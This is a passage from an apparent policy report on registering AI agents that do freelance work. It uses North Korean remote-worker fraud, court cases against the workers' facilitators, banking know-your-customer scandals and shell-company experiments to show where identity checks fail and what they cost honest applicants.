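Some lawyers would conclude that agents need no registration. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, a law professor who argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes harm. The law already has answers, and Air Canada's defence failed without any new statute. One reader made a similar point in reply to Hadfield and colleagues' proposal for agent IDs. Under the AI Act, the reader noted, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on the system or substantially modifying it, which assigns "accountability by conduct rather than by registration". The reader conceded that this covers only high-risk systems.

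The argument is convincing when everyone knows who the principal is. Moffatt bought tickets on Air Canada's own website, so a registry entry for the chatbot would have added nothing. But a rule that makes users responsible for their agents does not identify the user. UNCITRAL considered a disclosure rule, and the examples discussed included the identity of whoever deployed the system, but it left the matter to other laws. A country could therefore adopt the whole Model Law and still let the consultant's agent work anonymously.

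The client also has to prove whose agent it was. A consultant facing a $60,000 claim has a strong incentive to say that someone stole the password. UETA lets the client prove attribution in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure was reliable, and the commissioners note that such evidence may be needed to rebut a claim that a hacker intervened. A digitally signed agent ID could provide such evidence. Blycha and colleagues, who also propose a registry, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Registration could therefore give clients evidence they need without changing the existing rules.

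### Defendants the law cannot reach

Registration would help most when the principal is unknown. Suppose the consultant's account belongs to someone who rented it out. The client can sue the account holder and ask a court to order the platform to hand over payment records, but may still not learn who controls the agent. A registry would solve this only if it had checked who controlled the agent, because otherwise it would list the account holder as the principal.

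A foreign principal may be easy to name but too expensive to sue. Moffatt had no lawyer, paid C$125 in tribunal fees and won on written evidence against an airline within the tribunal's jurisdiction. The Canadian payroll client would have to get a judgment and then enforce it in Portugal, which could easily cost more than the $2,000 fee. Registering the principal would not give a Canadian court power over assets in Portugal. Registration could help more if it required principals to accept the jurisdiction of the client's courts or appoint a local representative. The AI Act similarly requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU.

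Registration does not by itself protect the client if the agent's principal is insolvent. If the consultant owes $60,000 and has $3,000, the client will lose most of its money even with a passport copy, a signed agent ID and a favourable judgment. To avoid that loss, the client would need insurance, a deposit or a solvent co-defendant. The operator may be the best candidate for co-defendant, but only if the client can prove that the operator was negligent too.

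## What does North Korean remote-worker fraud show about identity checks?

An identity check at hiring can correctly confirm an identity that doesn't belong to the person who will do the work. North Korean IT workers have exploited this for years to hold remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names. They are human, so they differ from AI agents in important ways, but they get past the same kinds of checks that a platform would apply to the consultant in the payroll job. Their employers have already experienced the payroll client's worst case, in which the contractor's name leads to someone else.

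The fraud brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to a US Treasury figure cited in Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85–90% of what the workers earn and spends some of that money on nuclear weapons, according to the FBI's public notice of 13 October 2026, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*.

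### How the workers get past each check

Matthew Knoot, of Nashville, helped a North Korean worker in China pose as "Andrew M.," a real American whose identity Knoot's co-conspirators had stolen. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, companies that thought they had hired Andrew M. shipped laptops to Knoot's home. Knoot installed remote desktop software on the laptops, which let the worker use them from China while appearing to be in Nashville. The companies paid more than $250,000 in about a year, and tax records listed most or all of it as the real Andrew M.'s income.

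Larger schemes use more helpers, whom officials call *facilitators*. The stages below combine the court cases with the FBI's notice.

| Stage | What the employer checks | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Name, ID document, work history | The name belongs to a real person, who has rented it out or lost it to thieves |
| Interview | A face and a voice on video | A paid stand-in attends, or the worker poses as the applicant |
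| Onboarding | Drug test, fingerprints | A paid American supplies them |
| Equipment | A delivery address in the US | A facilitator lives there and keeps the laptop running |
| Daily work | A login from the company's own laptop | The laptop is in the US, but the worker controls it from abroad |
| Pay | Bank account, taxpayer number | A facilitator or front company owns the account, and the number is the victim's |

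Many of these checks return a correct result. Andrew M. was a real person and the Nashville address was real, but the address was Knoot's, and someone in China did the work. None of the checks in the table tests whether the name, the address and the work belong to the same person.

The worker may need less help on freelance platforms, because often no one has to receive a laptop for them. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, describes workers who open accounts with images of other people's ID documents and then do the jobs themselves. The Record reported that South Korea's government reviewed how several freelance platforms verified identity and concluded that North Koreans could get work through them. A live face check like Upwork's is harder to pass with a borrowed image, but the FBI's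 October notice describes Americans who appear on camera for the workers and verify fraudulent identities for money.

A rented identity is also harder to detect than a stolen one, because its owner has a reason to keep quiet and can appear on camera again whenever the platform asks. The real Andrew M., whose identity was stolen, had every reason to complain after learning of wages from a stranger's job.

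### What the court cases add

American prosecutors have mostly convicted facilitators, because the workers themselves are usually out of reach. These are the cases with the fullest figures:

| Facilitator | Active | Identities | Companies | Workers' earnings | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–2024 | More than 80 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
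| Oleksandr Didenko | 2021–2024 | Up to 871 | 40 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 60 months |
| Erick Prince | 2020–2024 | For at least 3 workers | More than 64 | More than $943,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | 2022–2023 | At least 1 | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 18 months |

Kejia Wang managed the American side of the first scheme. At least five facilitators under Wang hosted hundreds of company computers in their homes, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Shell companies without employees made the workers look like staff of American businesses. In early 2024, one overseas participant opened files, including export-controlled military data, at a Californian defence contractor.

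Overseas IT workers could get a name from one supplier and an address from another. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a website where they could buy or rent stolen identities from Didenko, a Ukrainian, and then use them on freelance platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. Didenko also gave them access to the American financial system through money transmitters, so they didn't have to open an account in person at a bank. In late 2023, he sent a computer to a laptop farm in Arizona at a customer's request, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ lauds series of gains against North Korean IT worker scheme*. Christina Chapman, who ran that farm, was sentenced to 102 months in prison.

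Facilitators took a small share of the revenue. The Wangs and four other Americans received nearly $700,000, or about 14% of their scheme's revenue. Prince got $89,000, about 9%, and Knoot $15,100, about 6%. CyberScoop also reports on three men who supplied American identities and hosted laptops; two of them also took drug tests for the workers. Together the three made about $59,000 from salaries of $1.28 million, less than 5%, and one earned only $3,500. At these rates, a name for the $2,000 payroll job would cost between $90 and $280. It might well cost less, because most of these facilitators also had to keep laptops running.

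The convictions did little to repay the employers. The Wangs' scheme cost them at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage, but the court ordered Kejia Wang to pay only $29,236 in restitution. Knoot's victims spent more than $500,000 on auditing and repairing their systems and were due $15,100. The companies may have other claims, but eight of the Wangs' co-defendants were still at large in April 2026, and a facilitator who took a small share of the money is unlikely to be able to pay for all of the damage.

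Court records show that a scheme can get past ordinary hiring checks at dozens of companies for three or four years. Because no indictment follows when a company turns away a suspicious applicant, the records include only failed checks and cannot show how often identity checks work.

### Why the FBI recommends "identity in depth"

On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, the seizure of about 187 devices and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the two arrested men allegedly helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. Much of the FBI's notice, published the same day, concerns how the workers have adapted to better detection.

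First, they now keep more laptop farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose fewer jobs in a single raid. The seizures are consistent with this. Searches in the Wang case in October 2024 recovered more than 70 laptops and remote access devices from eight locations, about nine per location. In June 2025, according to the Justice Department, the FBI took about 137 laptops from 21 premises, between six and seven each. The Texas operation averaged fewer than five devices per home. Some of these counts include equipment other than laptops, so the trend is approximate.

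The workers also pay facilitators to do more than host laptops. Americans now attend interviews and meetings, give fingerprints and urine samples, and rent out professional networking accounts with years of genuine history. The FBI says that the workers look for people under financial stress, and that some helpers do not know whom they are helping. Greig quotes the FBI as saying that paid facilitators made in-person threats against companies that had removed the workers' accounts.

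Subcontracting is the change most relevant to agents. Increasingly, a North Korean worker gets the job and then hires a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, to do it for a fraction of the salary. The name the employer has on file then belongs to one person, the laptop is in a second person's home, the North Korean worker controls the contract and the freelancer does the work. Even an employer that identified the freelancer could miss the North Korean involvement.

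For these reasons the FBI tells companies that no single indicator can reliably identify the workers. It recommends **identity in depth**, which means using several layers of detection and access control, and checking identity throughout employment. The phrase is adapted from "defence in depth" in computer security, where an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another. Remote desktop software is common among honest staff, and anyone may change banks or move. But a contractor who installs such software in the first week, changes bank accounts three times in two months and gives a new address each time deserves a closer look.

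Document checks are still of some use. The FBI says that employers can "raise friction" for the North Korean workers by using live verification, a passport requirement or E-Verify, the American government's system for confirming that a new hire may legally work. It warns against relying on lists of banned names, which can shut out qualified applicants and hurt victims of identity theft. The real "Andrew M.", for example, would struggle to find a job if every employer blocked his name.

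### What investigators saw from the inside

Three investigations published in 2026 show in more detail how the checks fail. In the first, the security company Nisos mailed a laptop to a suspected worker after coordinating with the FBI. NBC News reports that Nisos could then observe the group's facilitators and hierarchy. Rejecting the applicant would have been safer, but Nisos would have learned nothing about the people behind the application.

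Huntress, another security company, found suspected workers by comparing documents. Its *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* covers several cases at client companies, including three suspected workers at an Australian healthcare business. Two supposedly unrelated new hires had ID documents that the same police station had issued one day apart, according to ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant*. Someone had also photographed both documents on the same iPhone, eight minutes apart. A reviewer who saw only one document would have had neither clue. Job performance may not expose these workers either, because they often do the legitimate job they were hired for, according to Huntress, as quoted in Security Affairs' *North Korea-linked IT Workers Are Getting Hired Inside Western Companies*. Huntress also found suspected workers outside programming, in sales, marketing and medicine,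 according to Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT*.

The most detailed account is *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026). McKenzie, an independent researcher, obtained invitations to two online workspaces of a North Korean group and followed a recruit through her first three weeks. The recruit had no technical skills. The group chose her for her spoken English, to work as a "caller" who attends interviews and client meetings while developers do the work. Within days she was in an interview with a client's chief executive. A video interview would have shown the client that she was real, fluent and friendly, but not who would write the code.

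A shared workbook listed about 1,200 identities in preparation, with birthdays generated before names. It held full personal and bank details for only three real American women. This is one group seen by one researcher, but the contrast suggests that identity checks do make fraud harder. The group can fill profile pages with invented people almost effortlessly, but to pass a serious document or bank check it needs the details of a real person, who has to be deceived or paid and may go to the police.

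### How many honest applicants a check would flag

The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives", and simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for remote work and 50 of them are fraudulent. A check catches 90% of the fraudulent applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
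|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The check looks accurate, yet only 45 of the 244 people it flags, or 18%, are fraudulent. In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who are fraudulent, *s* the share of those that the check catches and *f* the share of honest applicants that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

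*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When fraud is rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters much more than the catch rate *s*. A perfect catch rate would add only five correct alarms and raise the share of alarms that are correct from 18% to 20%. For half the alarms to be correct, the check could flag no more than about 0.45% of honest applicants.

One way to make more of the alarms correct is to add a second check. If it had the same error rates and the platform applied it only to the 244 applicants flagged by the first, it would flag about 41 fraudulent applicants and 4 honest ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be correct. However, nine or ten fraudulent applicants would get through instead of five. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A facilitator with a genuine passport will probably pass the video call too, because their face matches the photo. An honest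 applicant who travels a lot may fail both a location check and a check for shared internet addresses.

How the platform treats flagged applicants therefore matters as much as the check itself. Rejecting them automatically would deny 199 honest people a chance of work. Talking to each of them for half an hour would take 122 hours of staff time, or less than three hours for each fraudulent applicant in the group. That seems reasonable, given that a few of Knoot's victims spent over half a million dollars cleaning up.

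The same formula applies to a check for undeclared agents, but nobody knows the value of *p*. If a tenth of the 10,000 applicants were undeclared agents, the check would produce 900 correct alarms and 180 false ones. If only five were, it would produce four or five correct alarms and about 200 false ones. A platform would need to estimate how common undeclared agents are before it could justify suspending accounts based on such a check.

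### What carries over to AI agents

The fraud already relies on AI. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) reports that North Korean groups are expanding their use of AI, to varying degrees. Microsoft places Jasper Sleet, its name for the fake IT worker operation, at the highest of four stages of adoption, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). The operation uses AI to write CVs and interview answers, and to keep the details of several invented workers consistent. McKenzie saw whole biographies produced with ChatGPT, and Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes candidates who sometimes repeated AI-generated answers word for word. Humans still direct the operations. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reported that hostile groups were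 only beginning to experiment with AI agents, and not at scale.

The consultant in Portugal could likewise pass Upwork's check honestly and then give the password to an agent. Unlike Knoot's victims, the payroll client would at least know whom to sue.

Checks that continue during the contract help less with agents than with people. Repeating the face check shows only that the consultant can still appear on camera. The client could also ask the consultant to explain yesterday's change to the overtime module. Such a question might well have exposed McKenzie's caller, but an agent can brief the consultant on its work in seconds. The client would have to tie the check to the actions themselves to find out who is performing them.

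A legitimate, openly declared agent could also show several of the usual warning signs of fraud. The joint alert advises platforms to look for accounts that stay logged in for unusually long periods or record unnaturally high working hours. It advises clients to be wary of contractors who charge below the market rate or seem to be several people. A platform that admits agents must therefore know which accounts they use, or it will either constantly flag honest agents or start ignoring signs that still expose human fraud.

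Huntress's discovery of the two photographs suggests that platforms might be able to check identity better than clients can. The client with the payroll problem sees only one contractor and one set of documents. A platform can see whether several contractors share a document, device or bank account, so it could spot one operator running agents through a dozen rented accounts. But a platform sees only its own records, so it could miss an operator who spreads the accounts over several sites.

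### Where the comparison fails

North Korean workers cannot comply with the rules. They work under state direction and, according to the joint alert, hiring and paying them may break the law in many countries. If they gave their real names, they would lose the job. But the consultant can connect an agent openly and still get paid. Most principals would probably do the same if it took little money or effort and clients did not punish them for it. The fraud is therefore good evidence about determined evaders but not about how many ordinary principals would evade.

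North Korean teams also have a limited number of workers. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* describes an organisation with recruiters, facilitators and workers who fill in timesheets, and McKenzie's group had nine active members. Each worker needs time to learn the job, keep up the pretence in meetings and sleep. An operator of AI agents can copy an agent rather than recruit another worker, so verified identities could become the main limit on how many contracts the operator takes. A rule of one account per person would then restrict the operator more than a North Korean team, but only if the platform also noticed when one account took on more work than its owner could plausibly supervise.

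The American investigations depended heavily on physical objects. Companies shipped laptops to real addresses, where investigators with warrants found them. The payroll client sends only a login, and the consultant's agent runs on rented servers in Ireland, so there may be no house to search. The $2,000 fee still has to reach an account that somebody controls, so the payment is one of the few trails an investigator could follow.

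## How well have identity rules worked in banking?

Identity rules have given banks records on most of their customers, but they have not reliably kept criminals out. In some of the largest scandals, the bank never found out whose money it was handling. In others, the bank had reason for suspicion but did little, often because acting would have cost it money. Many proposals for AI agents copy these rules, and the $2,000 fee for the payroll repair has to pass through a bank or payment firm that already applies them.

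### How the duty fell on banks

Criminals with large profits need banks, because cash is bulky, conspicuous and hard to move across borders. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments began requiring banks to establish who their customers were and to report suspicious transactions. The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments founded in 1989. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2020) explain in *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* that the FATF writes a rule, each country puts it into national law, and banks apply it to their customers. National authorities can punish a bank that breaks the rule, and the FATF can blacklist a country where too many banks break it.

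The duty is *risk-based*, which means a bank should look harder at customers who seem more dangerous. A consultant with a local address and a steady income needs less scrutiny than a company in the British Virgin Islands that belongs to another company in Belize. The bank itself assigns the risk rating, which determines how many documents it asks for and how closely it watches payments.

Penalties give banks a reason to do this unprofitable work. American prosecutors can charge a bank with failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, as well as with laundering money. Three cases show how large the failures and the penalties have been:

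| Bank | Period | Money involved | Part linked to crime | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC's American bank | 2006–2009 | Over $670 billion in unmonitored wire transfers from Mexico | At least $881 million in drug money | $1.9 billion |
| Danske Bank's Estonian branch | 2007–2015 | About €200 billion from customers outside Estonia | No exact figure, but a large part was probably suspicious | $2.06 billion in the US |
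| TD Bank | 2018–2024 | About $18.3 trillion in unmonitored transactions | More than $670 million | About $3 billion |

The totals for HSBC and TD count transactions the banks failed to monitor, including a great deal of ordinary business, so they don't show how much was criminal.

### Customers the bank never identified

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired an Estonian subsidiary when it bought a Finnish bank in 2007. The subsidiary, which soon became a branch, had several thousand customers who were based outside Estonia, including many from Russia and other former Soviet countries. The branch often did not know who owned its corporate customers, according to the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), which the law firm Bruun & Hjejle wrote for Danske. In February 2014 an employee told three of the bank's auditors that this was because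 recording the owners could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information.

Some of the branch's customers were unregulated intermediaries that moved money for their own clients. An internal memo from October 2013 proposed helping ten of them send money abroad through bond trades, and acknowledged that the branch did not fully know who the end clients were. An earlier draft added that the arrangement could be used for money laundering, but a member of the branch's management had those words taken out.

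Headquarters in Copenhagen missed this partly because the branch ran on its own computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian. Danske had planned to move the branch onto the group's system but gave up in 2008 because of the expense. In August 2013 the group's internal auditors checked whether the branch's files were complete, and rated its KYC controls as "reasonable" and its documents as "generally sufficient". A whistleblower contacted headquarters that December, and within six weeks the auditors reported that they could not identify the beneficial owners.

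Danske's branch was an extreme case of a common failing. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by the British regulator, which found that a third of banks did not establish the real owner of a corporate account even when the risk of money laundering was very high.

A bank can also identify its customer correctly and still not know whose money it is handling. HSBC's American bank knew exactly who HSBC Mexico was, since the two belonged to the same group and HSBC Mexico was one of its largest Mexican customers. The American bank knew far less about the people who deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash at HSBC Mexico each day, according to the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. A freelance platform could end up in the same position with the operator in Singapore. The operator might be a respectable company that passes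 every check, while the platform learns nothing about the hundreds of principals whose agents the operator hosts.

### Banks that knew enough and did not act

HSBC had evidence of serious money-laundering risks in Mexico, but its American bank gave the country its lowest risk rating from at least 2006 to 2009. Because of that rating, the bank did not monitor $670 billion in wire transfers. It had also left its compliance department badly short of staff.

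The same settlement covered a more deliberate failure. Until 2006, other parts of the HSBC group deleted the names of customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions before sending payment messages to the United States. Some messages carried notes such as "do not mention our name in NY". The American bank's filters could not stop these payments because the messages no longer contained the information they searched for. The American bank's chief compliance officer had objected as early as July 2001. Agents that pass work to one another could lose identity information in the same way if any company along the route can delete it.

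TD Bank could afford more monitoring but chose not to fund it. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which barred budgets from rising year to year even as profits and risks grew. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), 92% of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. TD added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, although regulators and its own auditors kept raising concerns. It also let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close.

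Three laundering networks exploited this. The largest put more than $470 million through TD, mostly as cash deposited into *nominee accounts*, accounts in somebody else's name. Staff could see people arriving with piles of cash, but did not name the depositor in the required reports. The network had given staff gift cards worth more than $57,000. A second network moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts for a jewellery business. For a third, five bank employees issued dozens of cash cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia. The Justice Department put the combined American penalties at about $3 billion, the largest ever under the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main law against money laundering.

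Danske belongs in this group too. In 2007, the Russian central bank warned that the Estonian subsidiary's customers might be laundering billions of roubles a month. Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor nevertheless told Denmark's financial regulator, the FSA, that there were no problems. Estonian inspectors found deficiencies the same year. These customers were hard to give up. A 2014 presentation to Danske's executives attributed 90% of the Estonian branch's pre-tax profit to them. According to the Justice Department's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, the bank knew by February 2014 that some of them were doing highly suspicious things, but it lied about its controls to the American banks that handled its dollar payments. It pleaded guilty in December 2022.

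Better identity documents would have done little to prevent most of these failures. One of Danske's compliance staff wrote in September 2014 that the real question was how the bank used its KYC data. A registry of agents could have the same weakness. Even if the consultant's agent ID led to a correct name and to twelve complaints from earlier clients, the payroll client would still be at risk unless someone had to read the complaints and had the authority to suspend the agent.

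### How easy it is to buy an anonymous company

Scandals show how identity checks fail, but not how often. Three political scientists, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, measured how often they fail in an experiment called Global Shell Games. They wrote to firms that set up *shell companies*, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and own assets. International rules require the firms that set up these companies to find out who the real owner is.

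The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants from different countries. They found 3,773 firms through web searches, because no full list existed, and emailed each firm twice, at least three months apart, to ask what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed. Some consultants seemed harmless, others looked like possible corrupt officials or terrorist financiers, and a few offered to pay extra to avoid showing documents. The researchers chose at random which email each firm received, so any consistent difference in the replies must have come from the customer's profile.

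Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Overall compliance, tax havens, OECD and developing countries*, count 7,456 approaches to firms that sell companies. Of the firms' replies, including those that turned the customer away, 48.2% did not require certified identity documents and 22.1% did not require any photo ID. A later paper tabulates 7,146 of the approaches. In that paper, 616 firms offered a company without ID and 1,418 asked for some form of it, so about 30% of the firms willing to sell did not ask for ID.

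The researchers repeated the experiment a decade later, with slightly over 5,400 approaches to a larger set of firms. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two rounds (the published percentages do not add up to exactly 100):

| Result of the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
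| Firm wanted certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm wanted photo ID, not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm wanted no photo ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The lack of improvement is disappointing, because many countries had tightened their laws in between. However, the two sets of firms were different, and the paper treats the small decline as tentative. The experiment also records only what firms wrote in emails, and some may have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

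Rich countries did worse than the offshore centres they often criticise. In the first round, a customer had to approach an average of more than 25 offshore firms to find one that wanted no ID, compared with about 10 firms in rich OECD countries. American firms rarely answered foreign enquiries, but of the 660 that did, 274 offered a company without ID and only 62 asked for any. The study attributes the offshore centres' better record to years of international pressure, which suggests that rules can change behaviour when someone enforces them. Countries with stricter laws tended to have stricter firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

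Both firms and banks paid surprisingly little attention to risk. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) reports that firms replied in much the same way to obviously dangerous and harmless customers, though they were more cautious about terrorism. American firms also became more careful when the email falsely claimed that the tax authority enforced the ownership rules. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), researchers formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. The banks barely distinguished high-risk from low-risk companies. They also paid little attention to how much money the company offered to bring, so simple greed does not explain the result. The paper suggests that banks may just follow routines.

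A low failure rate is little comfort when the customer can keep asking. If each firm offers an anonymous company with probability *q*, and the firms decide independently, the chance of at least one offer after *n* emails is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At the second round's 10% rate, sending 22 emails gives a 90% chance of success. At 4%, roughly the offshore rate, it takes 57. If regulators cut the rate to 1%, it would still take 230 emails, which an agent could send in minutes. A principal who wanted to hide behind a company could therefore leave the search to the agent. Making the average firm more careful would not prevent this unless the most careless firms also improved or lost their access to customers.

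### Registers of beneficial owners

Some governments have tried to reduce this dependence on private firms by keeping *beneficial-ownership registers*, official records of who owns or controls companies. Britain opened its register to the public, so journalists and investigators could search it, but for years the registrar, Companies House, did not ask for proof that the entries were true. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found one owner listed as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another listed as Mr XXXXXX.

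More plausible lies caused greater harm. Danske's whistleblower reported that a customer of the Estonian branch had filed false accounts at Companies House. When the whistleblower pointed this out within the branch, an employee helped the customer file new accounts, which were also false. British partnerships were popular with the branch's foreign customers, perhaps because a British registration looked respectable.

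Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required new company directors and owners to verify their identity, and it gave existing ones a year to do the same. This should remove false names such as "Mr XXXXXX" from the register, but someone with a genuine passport can still pass the check while fronting for the real owner.

The United States went in the opposite direction. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information that Americans had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the duty now covers only certain foreign companies registered to do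 business in the country, and they don't have to report American owners.

The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relief for "millions of small business owners". The relief is real, since almost all of those who had to file were presumably honest. But if the consultant in Portugal formed a company in Wyoming and took the payroll contract in its name, the company would not have to tell FinCEN who owned it. A registry that linked the agent to the Wyoming company would not lead the client to the consultant unless the registry had done its own check of who owned the company. The American reversal also shows that registries are politically vulnerable, because a government can spend years building one and then empty it.

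### What the rules cost and achieve

Identity rules in banking have worked poorly, judged by the amount of criminal money recovered. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that member countries ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, calculated in 2020 that compliance costs were more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. These estimates all depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money. But even if the true total were only a fifth of the UN office's estimate, the share seized would still be about 1%.

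Defenders of the rules object that seizures are the wrong measure. If a launderer avoids a bank because he expects questions, there is nothing to seize, and no statistic records the deterrence. The objection is fair, but it also makes the benefit hard to prove. One rough test is how much criminals pay for help getting past the checks, because strong checks should make that help expensive. The gift cards at TD came to about 12 cents for every $1,000 laundered. The Americans who helped North Korean remote workers mostly kept between $50 and $140 of every $1,000. The comparison is loose, because the launderers surely had other expenses, such as paying the account holders. Still, 12 cents suggests that TD's checks deterred almost nobody, while an employer's checks on new staff at least forced the North Koreans to share their income.

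Records also help investigators long after a bank has failed to act on them. While it was operating, the Estonian branch reported 653 of its roughly 10,000 foreign customers to the authorities as suspicious. The later investigation had examined about 6,200 customers by September 2018 and found nearly all suspicious. About 3,500 stood out mainly because they shared addresses or other details with many other customers. In one group, 53 Danish partnerships used seven addresses in Copenhagen. About 1,700 other customers had payments that did not match the revenue in their public accounts. The bank could have made these comparisons years earlier from information it already held or could look up.

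The investigators could tell from those records who looked suspicious, but not whether anyone had committed a crime, because determining that usually takes more information than a bank has. This limit matters less to the payroll client, which already knows what went wrong with its database and mainly needs a name and address for a claim. Such records might therefore help in a dispute over a damaged database even if they are useless for stopping a launderer.

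Identity rules also harm honest customers. When the profit on an account is small and the possible penalty is enormous, a bank may refuse a whole category of customers instead of examining each one, a practice known as *de-risking*. A 2023 US government strategy listed small money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous countries and foreign banks with little business among the worst affected. Document requirements exclude people too. In a 2017 World Bank survey, about a fifth of adults without a bank account gave missing documents as a reason. Danske eventually closed its entire Estonian business with foreign customers, including any who were honest.

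Freelance platforms would face similar incentives. Suppose a platform keeps 10% of each contract, and a proper review of a new agent and its principal costs $150. The platform would earn $200 on the payroll job, which just covers the review. On a $300 contract it would earn only $30, so it would probably skip the review or turn the principal away. Heavy penalties for admitting a bad agent would push it towards refusal, and it would first turn away newcomers, people in poor countries and anyone with slightly unusual papers.

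### Forged documents

Many of the checks in Global Shell Games consisted of asking for a passport scan. In both rounds, about one approach in ten led to a request for ID that didn't have to be certified. Image generators have made this sort of check much weaker, because a customer can now produce a convincing picture of a passport that never existed.

In November 2024, FinCEN warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes. Criminals had used altered or generated images in identity documents, sometimes with stolen personal details, to open accounts that then received the proceeds of fraud. False identities were a large problem even before these tools spread. American financial firms linked about 1.6 million of their suspicious-activity reports from 2021, 42% of the total, to some misuse of identity.

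Banks can guard against generated images of passports by reading the chip in modern passports, which contains data digitally signed by the issuing government. Comparing customers with one another also helps, as in the Australian case where someone had used one phone to photograph two supposedly unrelated workers' documents minutes apart. But if chips and signatures make forgery harder, more criminals may turn to straw principals, whose documents are genuine.

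### Which lessons apply to agents

Banks' trouble with intermediaries applies directly to AI agents. HSBC's American bank and Danske's branch each had a customer who was acting for others, and neither did enough to find out who those others were. The main agent in the payroll job acts for the consultant, runs on the operator's servers and directs two sub-agents, so a check that stops at the first company it finds will often miss others involved.

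AI agents also need continued monitoring, perhaps more than bank customers do. A launderer with a new bank account needs time to move large sums without attracting attention, so a monthly review of accounts might catch them. Such a review would be far too slow for an agent with a login to the payroll system, which could copy every employee's bank details in its first minute.

Enforcement is harder to transfer to AI agents because banks need a licence, and there are few enough of them for supervisors to inspect. Banks also depend on one another to make foreign payments. In 2013 Danske's Estonian branch gave notice, by agreement, to one of the banks that handled these payments for it, which led Danske's executives to review the whole business with foreign customers. Inspectors had criticised the branch since 2007 without prompting such a review. The branch could still make foreign payments,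 because another bank apparently agreed to work with it. But a bank that loses every such partner can no longer send dollars, while an AI agent's operator can replace a lost hosting company by renting servers elsewhere.

In this respect, the operators of agents have more in common with the firms that sell shell companies than with banks. Those firms need no licence in many countries, and the researchers had to find them by searching the web. If governments told every operator to check its own principals, the results would therefore probably be closer to the experiment's than to the banks' record. Some operators would check properly, and principals with something to hide would use the ones that didn't.

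The payroll client has a stronger incentive than a bank to find out who really controls the agent, because the client would suffer the damage itself. A bank earns fees from a launderer and loses nothing when the money turns out to be criminal, unless a regulator finds out. The platform's position is closer to the bank's, because it earns its commission whether or not the account is in the name of the person who controls the agent.

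## How would an agent ID work?

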